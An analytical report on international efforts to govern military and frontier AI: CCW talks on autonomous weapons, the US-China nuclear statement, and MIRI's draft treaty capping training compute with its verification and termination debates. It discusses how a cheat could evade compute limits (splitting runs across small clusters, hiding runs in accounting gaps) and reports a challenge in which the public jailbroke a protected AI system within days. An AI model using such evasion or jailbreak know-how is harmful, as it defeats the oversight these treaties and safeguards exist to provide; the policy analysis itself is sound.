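The draft described an autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The word "identify" had caused one of the longest arguments of the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. An earlier version mentioned only selecting and engaging. Adding "identify" narrows the definition, because a state could argue that its weapon falls outside it if a person identifies the target and the machine does the rest.

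The final version, which the group adopted by consensus in September 2026, defines a system by what it "is capable of". In a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explains that the group considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function. Defining a system by its capability is the opposite of the choice in the laser protocol. It stops a manufacturer from escaping the definition by saying that it built the autonomous mode for some other reason.

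The definition apparently excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen, such as a particular formation, which was the chair's example. If an officer fires a missile at one chosen column of tanks, the missile may select which tank to hit and still fall outside the definition. It falls inside if the officer sends it to find any tanks in a valley. The distinction is sensible, but a column can scatter into a village before the missile arrives.

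The agreed text was weaker than the drafts in other ways. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The group cut references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced some of the most fundamental changes at the last minute.

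The group also left out the two additions the ICRC most wanted. One would have limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes that a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it, whereas a tank is still a military object.

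The other addition would have banned developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profiles otherwise represent people. The ICRC argues that such weapons would endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. This proposal is the closest in the talks to an absolute red line, because it would apply regardless of how much control a commander claimed to have.

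According to an article from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, the remaining text does little more than restate the existing law of war. That is fair for many of the prohibitions. But the parties now have an agreed description of the weapons, which any ban would need and which they had lacked for more than a decade.

### Two more years

In the week of 16 November 2026, the parties met in Geneva for the review conference they hold every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. The talks ended early on Saturday morning with a weaker decision, under which governments will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts will also recommend whether the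 accord should be legally binding.

The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The choice of verb may matter less than the objectors hoped, because the UN committee that wrote the 2024 convention against cybercrime also had a mandate to "elaborate" a text, and it produced a treaty. But that committee could vote when consensus failed, while the CCW's parties have to agree on everything.

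Russia led the opposition and used delaying tactics from the first day, according to *The Guardian*, as cited in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. Two months earlier, a Russian diplomat had told a preparatory meeting that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians. He agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to decide its form. The transcript is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

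The United States also prefers national guidelines to a treaty. Its delegates were more cooperative than Russia's, according to diplomats involved. In September they had asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Such exchanges could be useful, but they do not require a state to give up any weapon.

China was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. This position may require it to give up little. In working papers since 2018, China has described unacceptable autonomous weapons as having several features at once, including that nobody can stop them after launch and that they learn to exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, and a ban using this definition would not cover most real systems.

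The ICRC regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate. One of its officials, Cordula Droege, said the treaty it wants would set "red lines that should never be crossed", and stressed that it would not ban every autonomous weapon (The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a similar treaty that would ban weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. The coalition, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch had together asked for a one-year deadline (Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

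By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including a majority of the parties to the CCW (70 of 128). Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a protocol, and a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider it. Panama raised this possibility in September. But such a conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way as the original convention, which delegates adopted by consensus, so Russia could probably still block it.

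### The same drone with different software

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be unusually hard to verify. A remotely operated drone already has a camera, a processor, motors and a warhead. If its owner installs software that picks targets, it becomes an autonomous weapon but looks the same from outside. The owner can also remove the software before an inspector arrives.

The capability test covers a drone whose operators have switched off its autonomous mode, since the drone is still capable of attacking on its own. It is less clear whether the test covers a drone that would need a software update first. Reading "capable" to include every drone that could run such software would bring a large part of modern arsenals under the definition, but counting only software already on board would let a government keep the forbidden version on a server until a war began.

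The main proposal in the CCW talks is for each state to check itself. The December 2025 draft asked states to test their weapons, review any change that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets, and investigate incidents internally. In September, France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems among the unfinished questions. In wartime an army may update its drones every few weeks, and its own lawyers would decide which updates were significant enough to review. The draft did not provide for outside inspections. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the final report should require a state to share source code or training data.

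Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, suggested another method in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). The weapon's control station would record what the operator saw and ordered during each attack. The state would keep the recording secret but store a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the recording. If an attack later looked suspicious, inspectors could ask for that one recording and check it against the code.

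Recordings of an operator's actions would reveal much less about a weapon than its software would. Requiring them would also make a missing recording suspicious, much as the 1972 missile agreements made deliberate concealment a breach in itself. But a recording of someone pressing a button does not prove that the person made a real decision. And a government that had broken the treaty could blame a missing recording on enemy jamming, which would often be the real cause in other cases.

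The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not remove the problem of telling whether a weapon was autonomous. Its wording closely follows the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A buried mine like this always explodes without anyone choosing the victim, so finding one is enough to identify a banned weapon, but an investigator who finds the remains of a drone beside a dead soldier still has to work out whether it had a pilot.

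### The mine ban, without the major powers

The Mine Ban Treaty is also the usual model for governments that want to negotiate without the consensus rule. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. They finished the text at a conference in Oslo, where a two-thirds majority could have outvoted objectors, and 122 states signed in December 1997.

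The treaty achieved a good deal even though the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them has almost disappeared. Landmine Monitor, a research project run by campaigners, recorded more than 9,000 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The number rose above 6,000 again in 2024, partly because of wars in countries such as Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine.

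The treaty has no standing inspectorate. Parties report every year on their stockpiles and minefields, and a majority can send a fact-finding mission to a state suspected of a violation, though this has never happened. The system works tolerably well because mines stay in the ground, where villagers, doctors and clearance teams find them.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. This is legally doubtful, because a party at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war ends.

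The five governments gave notice and left openly instead of laying mines in secret, so to that extent the treaty worked as intended. But all five border Russia, which never joined, and they stopped accepting a one-sided ban when they thought they might have to fight. Autonomous drones are probably more important to a modern army than mines, so the same countries would be even harder to recruit for a treaty that Russia hadn't joined.

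A treaty of willing states could still restrict exports, make companies and banks wary of the weapons, and give soldiers in member states a clear rule. It would need a forum, and the UN General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote. In October 2026, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). But some supporters of a treaty would rather stay in Geneva. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them elsewhere and losing the participation of states that have the weapons.

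### Nuclear weapons and the declaration in Spain

The United States and China have agreed on one narrower limit. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's account of the meeting included almost the same sentence.

Neither leader signed anything, and each government published its own account. The phrase "affirmed the need" expresses a shared opinion, so this was almost certainly a political commitment and not a treaty. It also had no verification. A government could hardly prove it was complying without showing a rival how its nuclear command system works, and it may be less willing to reveal that than anything else.

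The sentence in the joint statement covers only the decision to launch. Suppose an AI warning system wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles and advises the president to launch within six minutes. If the president follows the advice, a human has made the decision, and neither government has broken its commitment. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further and committed the US to a human role in all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. Similar wording in the joint statement would at least have covered the warning.

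The statement was still worth having, because neither government gave up anything it was known to want, and each can now quote the other's words if it sees signs of an automated launch system. Both governments have been less willing to sign broader texts. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a nonbinding declaration of 20 principles. These included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. China and the United States declined to sign it. The United States and about 60 other countries had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024, so support for even voluntary principles had shrunk.

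| | Blinding lasers protocol | Mine Ban Treaty | September 2026 text on autonomous weapons | 2024 US-China statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | About 110 states parties | About 160 states parties, without the major military powers | Nobody, beyond the law that already applies | Nobody in law |
| What exactly does it ban? | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind permanently | Using, making, keeping or transferring anti-personnel mines | Mainly uses that the law of war already forbids | Nothing explicitly; it affirms that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
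| How would anyone see a breach? | Injured soldiers | Mines in the ground, casualties and annual reports | National reviews and internal investigations | No agreed way |
| Who decides that there was one? | Each state for itself | The parties, by majority if they send a mission | Each state for itself | Each government for itself |
| What follows? | Protest, and prosecution where national law allows | Pressure from other parties, and criminal penalties in national law | Whatever existing law provides | Protest |

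## Draft treaties that limit AI training by counting computing power

Governments have not negotiated a treaty on frontier AI. The closest equivalent is a draft by private researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles in treaty language, with the reasons and precedents for each. MIRI's leaders argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, would cause human extinction if built with present methods. People who doubt this can still learn from the draft because it answers all five questions.

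### A ban with a number attached

Article I of the draft forbids each party to develop superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test a model for that ability, the draft requires the parties to assume that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser under the Biological Weapons Convention has to show that a laboratory lacks a peaceful purpose, whereas an accuser under the MIRI draft would have to show only how much computing power was used.

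| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | The developer submits its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, apart from exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup>, to retrain a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

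The thresholds resemble the quantities that trigger declarations and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, except that the draft bans training above the highest one. This ban is stricter than the EU's rule for systemic risk, which has a threshold ten times higher and only places extra duties on developers that pass it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, three times the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that were already above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily. The draft's commentary cites as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of ships they already had.

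The MIRI draft limits the computing power used in training, which inspectors can count, though the MIRI team accepts that it is only loosely related to the danger. The team would rather have limited what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing it afterwards may be too late, because a dangerous model would then exist and someone would have to control every copy. The negotiators of the 1974 test ban did directly limit what they cared about, the yield of a bomb, and then spent years arguing over how to measure it.

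### How long does it take to reach the limit?

The number of operations in a training run depends on four things:

*operations* = *chips* × *speed* × *utilisation* × *time*

Speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. The draft uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its unit. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in a low-precision number format suited to training. The MIRI team assumes a utilisation of 50%.

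A small cluster of 16 chips therefore performs 16 × 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 operations per second, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. At that rate, 10<sup>24</sup> operations take 63 million seconds, or two years. A large cluster of 100,000 chips is 6,250 times as fast and takes 2.8 hours.

| H100 chips | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> (approval needed) | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> (banned) |
|---|---|---|
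| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

This is why the draft starts regulating clusters at 16 chips. Any larger cluster must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would affect few hobbyists. Someone who stayed just under the threshold would have to run their chips continuously for two years to complete an illegal training run. At the other end of the table, an inspector who visited a big data centre once a week could miss dozens of illegal training runs, so the draft requires continuous monitoring.

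A cheat could also split the training among clusters in different buildings. A hundred clusters of 16 chips would reach the limit in about a week with no loss of efficiency, or in 73 days if slow connections wasted nine-tenths of their computing power. The draft counts chips that share a job as one cluster wherever they are, and it bans research into this kind of distributed training. Finding such a network would still be difficult, since each site would draw only about 11 kilowatts for its chips, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

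### Who would run it

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Under the council, a technical body would keep the registers, coordinate the inspectors and propose new limits. The technical body's director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The signatories of the September 2026 Call for Control asked UN members to explore a new institution, but they presumably had a less powerful one in mind.

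Other states that joined would have no vote on the council. The council could also amend the treaty on its own authority, so Brazil or Germany might be bound by terms it had never accepted. The main incentive to join is that only parties could buy AI chips or own large clusters of them.

Each party would have 120 days to find all its clusters of more than 16 chips and bring them into declared facilities. This deadline is probably unrealistic, because Scher and colleagues also give a timetable in which authorities register clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but take up to two years to register the rest. By these estimates, many parties would be in breach by the fifth month.

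As well as limiting chips, the draft restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose models, design more efficient AI chips and manufacture them. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Each government would have to punish forbidden research in its own country. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

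Under the MIRI draft, any party could request a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have 24 hours to open the site. But both council members, the United States and China, would have to approve the inspection first, so each could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no state such a veto. The MIRI draft relies instead on the two countries' intelligence services and on whistleblowers, who would get asylum and protection from retaliation.

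### Sanctions, then sabotage

A party accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a breach, it could impose extra monitoring, make the party give up chips or call for sanctions.

Article XII goes well beyond any treaty on weapons of mass destruction. As a last resort, it lets a single party sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities, even in states that never joined, if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. The authors note that states already carry out such attacks, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and argue that explicit rules would deter cheating better and make abuse harder.

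The legal basis for this is weak. The draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not obviously an armed attack. A state outside the treaty would keep all its rights under the Charter, which also prevails over other treaties where they conflict. In practice, a state could misjudge a data centre, as the United States misjudged Soviet test yields in the 1980s, and launch an airstrike as a result. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto any finding against itself.

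### Starting small

The authors know that no government is ready to sign this, so they sketch a route in six stages.

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential lists of their most important AI systems every year and give notice of major training runs.
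3. They test verification methods and negotiate the limits.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. Governments allow its development under joint safeguards.

The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 would fit into the second stage. The first two stages don't require anyone to train less. That makes them easier to accept, but a government could therefore complete both without showing any willingness to stop.

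### Checking a rival's computers

Two reports examine how one state could check another's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long each verification method would take to develop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sorts the methods into six layers, three that rely on hardware and three that rely on people.

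| Method | What it detects | How ready it is | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers, inspections and cameras | Declared chips that have moved or disappeared | Under a year | The location and size of data centres |
| Chips that report their own location | Chips far from where they should be | 2 to 4 years | A rough location |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Nothing, but they stop separate groups from joining one large training run | Under a year | Very little, since inspectors see no code |
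| Power and network readings | Chips doing something other than their approved work | Under 2 years | Code, while inspectors record what approved work looks like |
| Repeating part of the declared work | False declarations | 1 to 5 years | Code, data and the model itself, if security fails |
| Devices that monitor chips or intercept their traffic | Undeclared work on known chips | 2 to 5 years | The contents of that traffic, if security fails |
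| Intelligence | Hidden data centres and smuggled chips | Now | The accuser's sources, if it shares its evidence |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any breach | Now | Whatever else the person knows |

New chips are easier to track than old ones, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and training on 1,000 of those could reach the draft's limit in 12 days. Satellites can spot a data centre with more than 10,000 chips by its size, heat and power lines. To find one with fewer than about 1,000 chips, investigators would depend mostly on sales records and informants.

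Finding the chips does not reveal what they are being used for. An operator could keep a log of every job, and inspectors could repeat a random sample of the jobs in a secure data centre that both sides trust. If the results matched, the log would probably be accurate. Ideally the centre would report only "match" or "no match", so that neither side learned the other's secrets. Nobody has built such a centre, and each government would suspect the other of planting spyware in it.

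The operator must then show that it has too little unexplained chip time left for an illegal run. Reaching the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours a month, so its operator would have to account for more than 96% of them. Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory, which can make a run larger than declared. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run declared as 10<sup>25</sup> operations really took 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The difference has a legitimate cause, but it is five times the limit, and a cheat could hide an illegal run in a gap of that size.

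Slowing the connections between chips avoids much of this. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to it, while chips that answer text questions send each other very little. Inspectors could let chips communicate quickly within groups of 128 but only slowly with other chips. This requires cameras and cheap equipment but not access to code, though it might also block permitted work with images and video. A single group could still reach the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three months, so the method would better suit a limit ten times higher, which would take a group two and a half years to reach.

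The RAND paper's methods are also mostly aimed at much larger violations than the MIRI draft treaty would have to catch. The paper covers uses of thousands of chips for several months, and even 2,000 chips running for two months perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Baker and colleagues hope that six largely independent layers would make up for one another's weaknesses. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent, even chance of exposing a secret project, the project would escape all three one time in eight. In practice, a government that keeps its scientists loyal or frightened weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. The hardware layers would not depend on anyone's conscience, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. A 2024 estimate put secure controls inside chips two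 to five years away, and in late 2025 the MIRI team knew of no significant progress since then.

### A limit that has to keep falling

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. The MIRI team uses an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. To keep blocking the same models, a limit that starts at 10<sup>24</sup> would therefore have to fall to

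10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 3<sup>*t*</sup>

after *t* years. That is about 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> after three years. After a little over four years it reaches 10<sup>22</sup>, which 16 chips can perform in a week. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which the authors consider wrong as well as impractical. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven on its own.

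The authors propose restricting research, though they dislike the idea, because they think a treaty limiting only computing power would fail. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, and they expect most researchers to obey the law. They also cite American nuclear law, under which some information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, although the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

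Their argument for the restriction is sound, but it undermines the treaty's main attraction, which is that chips can be counted and come from a few factories. A new training method may be only a page of mathematics, and they admit that a project with a few researchers and ordinary computers could go unnoticed. They also wrote in 2025, when it was not obvious that AI systems could contribute much to AI research by answering questions and writing code. AI systems now do a good deal of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI. The drafters say that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. A treaty signed now might already need those more invasive controls.

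### Harmless giants and dangerous small models

Any limit on computing power will sometimes restrict projects it isn't meant to restrict. A company might need an enormous training run for a model that only forecasts the weather, and would have to ask the technical body for an exception. The draft explicitly encourages AI for drug discovery, although such software can also propose poisons. It would also let people keep using models trained before the treaty. For example, they could still use GPT-6 Astra to find software flaws, since the treaty would limit only its further training.

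The treaty's drafters accept most of this. They designed it to prevent superintelligence and left today's misuse largely to other measures. Scher and Thiergart likewise call the size of a training run only a proxy for danger, and expect it to become a worse one. A computing limit could therefore replace at most the Beijing red line on self-improvement and perhaps part of the one on replication. Governments would still need separate rules on weapons, cyberattacks and deception.

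### Would anyone let the inspectors in?

The treaty would place heavy demands on the two leading states. American companies would have to show Chinese officials the code and data for every medium-sized training run, and Chinese companies would have to do the same for American officials. Military and intelligence data centres would also fall under the rules if they had enough chips. The draft provides for less physical access to these sites and more automatic monitoring, though other parties might reasonably suspect that a government that wanted to cheat would do so there.

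Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets and cost investors money. They think leaders who understood the danger would accept these drawbacks, since no government would tolerate a 10% chance of extinction from a nuclear plant. They also respond to the objection that registers of chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments, arguing that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be far worse and that several countries would share control of the monitoring.

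These replies depend on how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who puts it at 10% has a strong reason to accept the inspectors, while someone who puts it at one in a million would see a large surveillance system with little benefit. The American government, which rejects global governance of AI, is unlikely to accept resident Chinese inspectors without a major change of mind. The RAND paper suggests that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss might cause such a change, as the Cuban missile crisis did for nuclear weapons.

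### How the treaty would end

A permanent ban would also give up whatever benefits safe superintelligence might bring. The MIRI draft has no expiry date, but it suggests lifting the limits once researchers have a years-long record of solving safety problems and broadly agree that their methods work. It does not specify who would decide whether these conditions have been met.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a workshop paper from July, separates a relaxation condition, which raises the computing limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. A good condition should track the real danger, be easy to check, leave states some freedom and have worked before. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to check but unrelated to safety. A panel of experts could judge safety directly, but governments might distrust it or weigh the risks differently.

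Even a precise test could mislead governments. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system answer ten harmful questions, and none of them got it to answer all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If passing the private test had been a condition for relaxing the limit, governments might have raised it and learned within days that the system's protections could be broken.

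None of the treaties Finke surveyed ends automatically when it achieves its goal. The closest comparison is the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and its successor, New START, which capped the nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia.

| | Duration | Extension | Notice needed to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 15 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| New START | 10 years | Up to 5 years | 3 months |
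| MIRI draft | Unlimited | None needed | 12 months |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years | 2 years | 4 months |

All four let a party withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Such a treaty can also lapse, as New START did. The United States and Russia extended it for five years in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired.

Finke recommends that a new organisation spend the first five years working out when it would be safe to raise the limit. The parties would then have to accept its conditions. If they could not, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The idea comes from the ozone treaties, in which governments first agreed to study the problem and then set binding limits two years later. The AI limits, however, would apply from the start.

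A state that wanted the limits to end could refuse every proposed condition and extension. Under the MIRI draft, disagreement would keep the limits in place, because they stay until the United States and China both agree to change them. Which approach is better depends on whether one worries more about the limits ending too early or continuing after they are no longer needed.

The end of an AI treaty would also be more abrupt than the end of START. A country needs years to build many more missiles, but AI chips would still be in their data centres, and 100,000 of them could exceed the old limit in an afternoon. Finke's proposal assumes that a treaty would limit computing power but not ban research. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after five years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what had taken 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> at the start. The parties would probably need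 to lower the limit as algorithms improved, although the paper is mostly about when to raise it.

Finke chose four months' notice because that is about how long the fastest large data centre took to build. A party that saw an outsider catching up could leave in time to stay ahead. The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder. During its year of notice, a departing state would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines, and the others could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. A government leaving because it feared a rival would be unlikely to disarm first, so the right to withdraw might be of little use. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions, as MIRI notes.

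| | MIRI draft | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | States that join, and their companies through national law | Neither of the two essential states has shown interest |
| What exactly does it ban? | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, large undeclared chip clusters and some research | The limit must fall as algorithms improve, and the research ban is hard to define |
| How would anyone see a breach? | Chip tracking, resident inspectors, intelligence and whistleblowers | Small clusters and small research groups are hard to find |
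| Who decides that there was one? | The Executive Council, or a single state that claims to have credible evidence | The United States and China can each veto a finding against themselves |
| What follows? | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and possibly military attack | An attack could rest on a mistake and start a war |
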